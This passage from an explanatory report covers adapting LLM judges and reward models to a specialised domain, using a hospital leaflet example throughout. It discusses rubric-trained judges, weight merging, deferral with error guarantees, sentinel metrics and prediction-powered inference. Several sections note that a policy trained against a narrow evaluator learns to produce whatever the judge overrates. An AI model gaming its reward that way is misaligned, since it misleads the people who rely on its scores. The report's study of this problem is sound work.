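Another precaution is to mix general examples into the domain training data, so that an update that damages general judgement also raises the training loss. Cheng and colleagues found that more varied general data lowered domain accuracy by about one point, which is encouraging, but their experiment dates from 2023. Varied subjects may not be enough, since the 70-billion-parameter judge was trained on general requests and still got worse outside its training collection. GPT models had graded all of that data, so a hospital that mixes in general data should also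 use labels from several sources.

Training and rubrics can be combined. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared three judges with physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions. Its own trained judge had a macro F1 of 0.826, an untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.777, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.759. The trained judge's advantage over Qwen3-8B was 0.062 against one group of physicians and 0.037 against the other, so part of it may reflect one group's grading habits. These figures also don't show how the trained judge would do outside Chinese medical tasks. But they are a good reason not to assume that the largest general model, given a rubric, will always agree best with experts.

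### Merging weights

A laboratory can also add knowledge without any domain preferences, by merging a reward model with a language model that already knows the subject. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, did this with models that had started from the same base, so that each weight in one had a counterpart in the other. The merged weight is

λ × (language model's weight) + (1 − λ) × (reward model's weight).

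With λ at 0.35, a weight that is 0.30 in the language model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.17. The last layer, which turns the text's representation into a score, comes unchanged from the reward model. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (LLaMA-2, 7B) | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
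| Merged with a mathematics model | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuned on a few mathematics pairs | 94.7 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 79.1 | 68.7 |

Merging with the mathematics model added 17 points in mathematics. It also raised accuracy from 35.3% to 40.5% when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on a small set of pairs raised accuracy on those pairs from 84.4% to 90.2%, but the gain hardly carried over to RewardBench. Lin and colleagues found such a set more useful for choosing λ than for fine-tuning.

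The losses elsewhere were small, but this is weak evidence that merging preserves generality. On hard chat and safety, the original model already scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little ability to lose. Lin and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, used only 7-billion-parameter models, and did not test reinforcement learning. To use this method, a hospital would also need a medical language model built on the same base as its reward model.

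Researchers still merge evaluators. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) merges a judge trained on single answers with one trained on pairs, but only to compare the result with its proposed method, which trains one adapter on both kinds of data.

### Deferral with a guarantee

Deferral leaves the evaluator as it is and limits which cases it decides. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a mathematical guarantee. The laboratory chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and the method finds the cases on which the judge can stay within that rate.

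Jung and colleagues' method starts by estimating how confident the judge is in its verdict. The probability that a judge assigns to its own verdict is a poor estimate. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities, which cut the gap to 9.5 points. Examples with random labels cut it to 11.3, so most of the gain came from averaging over several prompts, and a hospital with only one nurse to label examples could expect much of the same benefit.

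The hospital next chooses a confidence threshold using labelled cases. Suppose the judge's confidence is above 0.95 on 200 leaflets that the nurse has also rated, and it disagrees with her on 12 of them, or 6%. The true rate could be higher, because these leaflets are only a sample. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 9%, which the true rate should exceed at most 10% of the time. This limit is below the 10% disagreement rate the hospital tolerates, so it tries a lower threshold. If 260 leaflets now qualify and the judge disagrees with the nurse on 22 of them, the observed rate is 8.5%, but the upper limit is about 11%. The hospital therefore stops searching and keeps the threshold at 0.95.

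A case below the threshold goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, then to a still stronger one, and finally to a person. Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using 500 labelled cases, a 90% agreement target and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Cases judged (%) | Runs that met the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, trusting its own confidence | 89.6 | 42.0 |
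| GPT-4, using the observed error rate | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| Three models, using the upper limit | 55.7 | 90.8 |

The upper limit barely reduced coverage and nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target. But the judges left 44% of the cases undecided. If the hospital produces 3,000 pages a week, about 1,300 would go to a nurse who can check thirty. The hospital would have to accept a lower target or have the system redraft the leaflets that the judges leave undecided.

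The guarantee covers the average over the cases the judges decide, so they could still miss a rare dangerous leaflet. It also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose a confidence of 0.95 means 94% agreement on colonoscopy leaflets but only 75% on chemotherapy leaflets. If the nurse labelled only colonoscopy leaflets, the calculation won't reflect the lower figure, and the judge will decide chemotherapy cases with an error rate of 25%.

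Thresholds set on one dataset can miss their error target on another. When *SCOPE* (2026) set thresholds on an easy benchmark and applied them to a harder one, the error rate reached 20% against a target of 10%. When it set them on the harder benchmark and applied them to the easy one, the error rate was 3.5–6.7%, so the judge abstained more than it needed to. The guarantee seems to hold better when the model writing the answers changes than when the subject does. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on some models' answers and tested on others', and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds and resetting them after a shift, which requires fresh labels from the new domain but no training.

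Zhang's learned deferral across three model sizes reached 89.40%, compared with 84.75% for the largest model alone, and used 0.415 of the compute. A system like this can beat its largest model only if the smaller ones are right on some cases that the largest gets wrong, so size is not a perfect guide to which judge should make the final decision.

A hospital can also route cases to different judges by subject. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used a small labelled set to decide which judges were worth calling on which kinds of case. On LLMBar, the benchmark with attractive wrong answers, their routing got 73.3% right with about 3.5 calls per case. The best single judge got 68.2%, and calling all seven every time got 66.9%. On ordinary chat preferences, a second judge added nothing, so their method stopped at one. An adapted judge doesn't have to be general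 if the hospital can identify each leaflet's ward before calling a judge, and sends the judge only leaflets from its own ward.

### Small general judges without extra training

Some judging may need no adaptation. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters, none trained specifically to judge. Each model saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the final answers. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 agreed with the program on 89.55% of 64,824 judgements from eight benchmarks.

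That figure is less impressive than it looks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that approved every solution would have matched the program about 89% of the time. The best judges did better than this on mathematics, at 92–97%, but reached only 76–80% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

The best way to use a judge also varied by subject. Of the 13 models that could give either a one-word verdict or long reasoning, 8 did better with the one-word verdict on mathematics, while 8 did better with reasoning on general questions. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning raised accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 71% to 95%. A hospital that chose its settings by testing on one task could easily choose badly for another.

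Phi-4 did worse at open-ended scoring. When the judges rated whole conversations from 1 to 5, it ranked ninth, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first, with 0.57. Rating a leaflet is more like rating a conversation than checking a sum, but the nurse could bring it closer to checking a sum by writing criteria that contain the answer, such as the exact dose.

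### Missing knowledge and cost

None of these methods reliably adds knowledge that is missing from both the model and the expert's input. A criterion such as "all doses are correct" helps only if the judge can already tell which doses are correct. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* found that a detailed rubric can even make a weak judge worse. Merging requires a language model that already has the domain knowledge. Deferral catches gaps in knowledge only when the judge's confidence is low, and a judge may have full confidence in a verdict that breaks a rule absent from its training and instructions.

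The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is uncertain, judges again, and abstains if it is still uncertain. That would help with a published guideline, but not with the hospital's own rule about which ward to phone at night. The hospital would have to put such rules in the prompt or in documents the judge can search.

Rubrics also multiply the number of calls. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 requests, or about 0.18 cents each. At that rate, checking 3,000 leaflets a week against ten criteria, with a separate call for each, would cost about $55. In reinforcement learning, a thousand updates with 500 leaflets each would need five million calls and cost about $9,000, or more with larger judges or longer explanations. Putting all ten criteria into one call would be cheaper, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judges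 agree less with people when a rubric is too complex. A small reward model needs only one pass per leaflet, so the incentive to replace a general judge with a narrow evaluator is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a narrow evaluator is also easiest to exploit.

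## How can a lab test whether adaptation is worth its cost?

Labs usually set aside part of their labelled data before training and test the adapted evaluator on it. If the nurse has rated 1,000 leaflets, the hospital might train its judge on 800 and test it on the other 200. Those 200 come from the same wards and drafting model as the other 800, the same nurse rated them, and nobody has optimised them against the judge. This test can show that agreement has improved within the domain, but it can't detect domain shift, drift or over-optimisation.

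### Four test sets

A fuller test compares the general evaluator with the adapted one on four sets of leaflets.

| Test set | How to build it | What poor results for the adapted evaluator suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh in-domain leaflets | Collect new leaflets from the same wards and have a second nurse rate them | The apparent gain came from familiar leaflets or the first nurse's habits |
| Nearby domains | Have the same drafting model write for other wards | Adaptation made the evaluator worse on new subjects |
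| Newer models | Give the requests from the first set to a newer drafting model | The evaluator will need retraining when the hospital changes models |
| Optimised outputs | Generate many drafts per request and keep the highest-scoring one | The evaluator is easy to exploit |

The second set changes only the subject and the third only the drafting model, so a loss on either has a fairly clear cause.

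For the fourth set, each evaluator has to choose its own winner from the drafts for each request. The nurse could then compare the two winners without knowing which evaluator chose which. If both evaluators were tested only on the drafts the adapted one scored highest, the test would be full of the adapted one's mistakes and would make the general one look better than it is. The hospital should repeat the comparison with, say, 8 drafts per request and then 64. If the adapted evaluator's winners are better than the general one's with 8 drafts but worse with 64, it is suitable only for choosing among a few drafts. A hospital that plans to use reinforcement learning also has to train a policy briefly against each evaluator, since training can produce outputs that selection never would.

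The general evaluator should have the nurse's rubric in its prompt. Otherwise the hospital could credit training with a gain that a page of instructions would have produced.

A nurse who can check thirty pages a week doesn't have to label every leaflet in the four sets. Because the verdicts are pass-or-fail, she only has to label the leaflets on which the two evaluators disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so her verdict wouldn't change which one scores higher.

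Suppose the general evaluator errs on 20% of leaflets and the adapted one on 12%, and they disagree on 20%. The adapted evaluator alone is then right on 14% of all leaflets, and the general one alone on 6%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 240 leaflets for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The evaluators would disagree on about 50 of them, and labeling those would take less than two weeks. These labels give the difference between the error rates but not the rates themselves, and they can't reveal a mistake that both evaluators make.

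### Sentinel metrics

An evaluator can get a high agreement score without judging quality. Suppose the nurse gives three colonoscopy leaflets 80, 85 and 90, and three chemotherapy leaflets 50, 55 and 60. An evaluator based only on the subject could give every colonoscopy leaflet 85 and every chemotherapy leaflet 55. Its scores would have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the nurse's, but they could not show which of two chemotherapy leaflets was better.

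In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built evaluators like this, which they call sentinel metrics, to find flaws in WMT's tests. One is Sentinel-cand, the translation-only metric from the WMT25 results. Of the other two, one uses only the source text and the other uses only the human reference. All three were trained on WMT ratings.

The table shows where the metrics would have ranked on Chinese-to-English translation at WMT 2023. The first column of ranks is based on a Pearson correlation over all translations together. The second is based on the average of correlations calculated separately for each source text's translations. Metrics too close to separate share a rank.

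| Metric | All translations together | Same source text only |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 3 | 11 |
| Sentinel, source only | 4 | 14 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 5 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |

The source-only sentinel beat COMET and GPT-4 without access to any translations. It had learned which texts are hard to translate, and hard texts tend to get worse translations. When the comparison is limited to translations of the same text, it drops to last place because it gives them all the same score.

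A high score for a sentinel is evidence that the test is flawed, but not proof that other metrics use the same shortcut. Perrella and colleagues found signs that some do. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel's scores, but at only 0.65 with the human ratings. It also almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators rated many of them as perfect or nearly perfect. Some of its similarity to the sentinel is unsurprising, because the two have similar designs and training data.

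Unlike the other sentinels, the translation-only sentinel can legitimately judge fluency. If it does nearly as well as a full metric, the test hardly penalises metrics that don't check meaning, and a fluent leaflet with the wrong dose could get a high score.

The hospital could make its own sentinel by training a copy of its judge on the same ratings but showing it only each leaflet's ward and length. If the copy agrees with the nurse almost as well as the real judge does, the test is too easy. The hospital can fix this by having the nurse rate several drafts on each subject and comparing only drafts on the same subject.

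Ties can also distort the comparison. WMT's segment-level measure treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and it uses the threshold that works best for each metric on the test data. This favours metrics with finely graded scores. When Perrella and colleagues added tiny random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's whole-number scores, the metric performed markedly better on data with few human ties. The same flaw could make a fine-tuned judge with decimal scores look better than a prompted judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

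### The break-even point

The first two test sets show how much out-of-domain traffic an adapted evaluator can handle before it does more harm than good. Suppose the general evaluator errs on 20% of all leaflets, while the adapted one errs on 12% in its own domain and 35% outside it. If a share s of the leaflets comes from outside, the adapted one makes fewer errors as long as

12(1 − s) + 35s < 20,

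which holds until s reaches 8/23, or about 35%.

Errors outside the domain may also do more harm. For instance, the hospital might adapt its judge to routine leaflets and then open a cancer ward, where a missed mistake is more dangerous. If each out-of-domain error does five times as much harm, the break-even point falls to 8 / (8 + 5 × 15), or about 10%. The table shows both versions for 1,000 leaflets, with an in-domain error as the unit of harm.

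| Out-of-domain share | Errors, general | Errors, adapted | Cost, general | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| 5% | 200 | 132 | 240 | 202 |
| 10% | 200 | 143 | 280 | 283 |
| 20% | 200 | 166 | 360 | 446 |
| 35% | 200 | 201 | 480 | 691 |
| 50% | 200 | 235 | 600 | 935 |

In general, the break-even share is g / (g + cl), where g is the gain in domain, l is the loss outside it, and c is how many times as serious an out-of-domain error is as an in-domain one. Only the differences between the evaluators matter, so the lab needs labels only for the leaflets on which they disagree.

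The break-even share depends heavily on the loss outside the domain, which is the number laboratories are least likely to measure. Suppose the hospital tests 100 leaflets from other wards. The evaluators disagree on 35, and the general one is right on 25 of those. The estimated loss is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 26. The break-even share could then be anywhere from 24% to 67% if errors inside and outside the domain count equally, or from 6% to 29% if errors outside count five times as much. A hospital with 15% of its traffic outside the domain could safely adapt under equal weights but would need more labels under the fivefold weight.

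If the hospital can recognise out-of-domain leaflets and send them to the general evaluator, s becomes the share it fails to recognise, which may be far below the break-even point. The errors avoided also have to justify the cost of labelling and training. If 10% of leaflets are out of domain and errors on both kinds of leaflet are equally serious, the adapted judge makes 57 fewer errors per 1,000 leaflets. That is a good return on a month of the nurse's time if the judge stays in use for a year, but a poor one if the hospital replaces its drafting model every quarter.

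### Correcting an average with a few labels

The break-even calculation assumes that the hospital acts on each score. If the hospital only wants to know the average quality of its leaflets, it can correct for the evaluator's errors with a method called prediction-powered inference. The evaluator scores every leaflet, the nurse labels a small random sample, and the hospital uses the average difference between their scores on that sample to correct the overall average.

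Suppose the judge's scores for a month's 12,000 pages average 82. The nurse rates a random 100 of those pages, and her scores average 76, while the judge's average for the same pages is 84. The judge therefore scores about 8 points too high, and the corrected average is 82 − 8 = 74. This is lower than the nurse's 76 because the judge scored her sample 2 points above the month's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for a sample of any size, meaning that it would be right on average over many random samples, however bad the judge is.

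An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, and a poor judge adds noise of its own. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = nurse's average + λ × (judge's average on all pages − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best λ is roughly the slope of the line that predicts the nurse's ratings from the judge's scores. If the best λ is 0.5 here, the estimate is 76 + 0.5 × (82 − 84) = 75.

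When the judge has scored many more pages than the nurse has labelled, the best weight multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the nurse's labels.

| Correlation r | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 110 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.59 | 153 |
| 0.80 | 278 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

On the SEAHORSE summaries, moving from the best prompted judge (0.50) to the fine-tuned metric (0.59) improves precision as much as adding about 15% more labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the same rule as the share of labels saved, which is about r². To match the precision of 100 labels alone, the hospital would need 75 with the prompted judge and 65 with the fine-tuned metric. If adaptation took 1,000 labels, the hospital would need about 100 such audits to save that many. A laboratory that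 only measures averages therefore has little reason to adapt.

The sample has to be random. If the nurse also checks leaflets from risky groups, as a good audit should, the hospital has to leave those extra leaflets out of the correction or weight them according to how likely it was to choose them.

### What a current sample protects

Drift makes this estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it as long as the labelled sample is current. If the judge's correlation with the nurse falls from 0.59 to 0.20 over the year, her 100 labels give the precision of 104 labels instead of 153, and the margin of error grows by about a fifth. If the correlation falls to zero, the judge's best weight is also zero and the estimate is just the nurse's own average.

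Correcting scores with an old sample can leave the estimate biased if the judge's error has changed since the sample was taken. If the judge was 8 points too generous in January and is 13 points too generous in December, January's correction leaves the estimate 5 points too high. The estimate will still look precise because the judge scored so many pages.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a correction across models can even reverse a comparison. Suppose 70% of the old drafting model's leaflets are good and 75% of the new one's are. The judge passes 90% of the old model's good leaflets but only 80% of the new one's, perhaps because of their style, and it wrongly passes 30% of the bad leaflets from either. It therefore passes 72% of the old model's leaflets and 67.5% of the new one's. A standard correction uses the judge's error rates to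 estimate the true share of good leaflets. If those rates were measured on the old model's leaflets, the correction gives 70% for the old model and 62.5% for the new one. The better model then looks worse by 7.5 points, compared with 4.5 before the correction.

A real judge's quality can vary by more than this depending on which model's answers it judges. Fiedler measured judge quality as the share of correct answers that a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1, so guessing scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction across models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, PPI++ with fresh labels for each model stayed reliable.

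Very small samples remain a problem, because the hospital has to estimate λ from the same labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the method with 100 to 500 human labels and a language model whose preferences correlated only weakly with people's. PPI++ barely improved on using the labels alone. A version that first learned which comparisons the model and people tend to agree on did much better.

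The same idea can speed up the detection of falling quality. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), where the data gradually changed, tests that combined predictions with labels raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used the same labels alone. A test that used only predictions raised the alarm earliest and with extremely high confidence, but before the change was large enough to count.

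None of this protects selection or training. The correction shows that the judge scores leaflets 8 points too high on average, but not which leaflets it overrates. Subtracting 8 from every score leaves the same draft in first place, and the policy would still learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Fresh labels on optimised leaflets would reveal a drop in quality only after it had happened. A hospital that uses its evaluator for selection or training therefore still needs the fourth test set.

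### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

If people are going to label a sample anyway, the best metric for measurement is the one that saves them the most labeling. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) ranks translation metrics this way. For each pair of systems, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each source text. The squared correlation between these differences is roughly the share of labels the metric saves, and the paper ranks metrics by its average over all pairs.

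The table shows the best metric on each of their six WMT datasets, with chrF for comparison.

| Dataset | Best metric | Labels saved | Labels saved by chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 2.7% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% |
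| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 7.9% |

Even the best metrics save less than a fifth of the labels. Differences between two translations of the same text are hard to predict, and predicting which texts are difficult does not help. A sentinel metric that uses only the source text would save no labels, because it would always give both translations the same score.

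Trained metrics rank first on all six datasets, but the datasets date from 2022 to 2024, before WMT switched to the harder texts on which such metrics lost their lead. The hospital shouldn't assume trained metrics would save as much on its leaflets.

Ranking metrics by labels saved gives a considerably different order from the usual system-level rankings. On English to German, an older version of COMET had the highest soft pairwise accuracy of 31 metrics but came tenth in labels saved. A metric can save labels even if it tends to score the worse translation higher, because a consistent error is easy to correct. The number of labels saved is therefore no guide to which metric to use without human labels.

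Gao, Sicilia and Shi also computed 95% confidence intervals from the GEMBA metric's scores alone, and only about 30% of these contained the true difference between the systems. When they corrected the intervals with a labelled sample, close to 95% contained it, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the labels alone.

How the hospital chooses which texts to label can matter more than which metric it uses. When annotators rated different texts for each system instead of the same ones, the variance of the human-only estimate rose by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. On most datasets, using the same texts for both systems therefore saved more labels than the best metric did. A hospital comparing two suppliers should give the nurse both translations of each leaflet before it spends money on a better evaluator.

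A lab should also avoid the standard significance test when it has few labels. With 20 labels and no real difference between the systems, the prediction-powered version gave a false alarm in up to 12.3% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. A test that randomly flips the signs of the differences kept the false-alarm rate close to 5%.

When there are many suppliers, labelling equally for each would waste effort on the weak ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing which system to label next with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so that the leader gets about twice as many labels as the runner-up. In simulations on WMT data, this ranked the top systems more accurately for the same budget. However, it makes the choice of labels depend on earlier results, which most prediction-powered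 methods don't allow. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a method that does allow this, but a hospital with only two or three suppliers can use a random sample.
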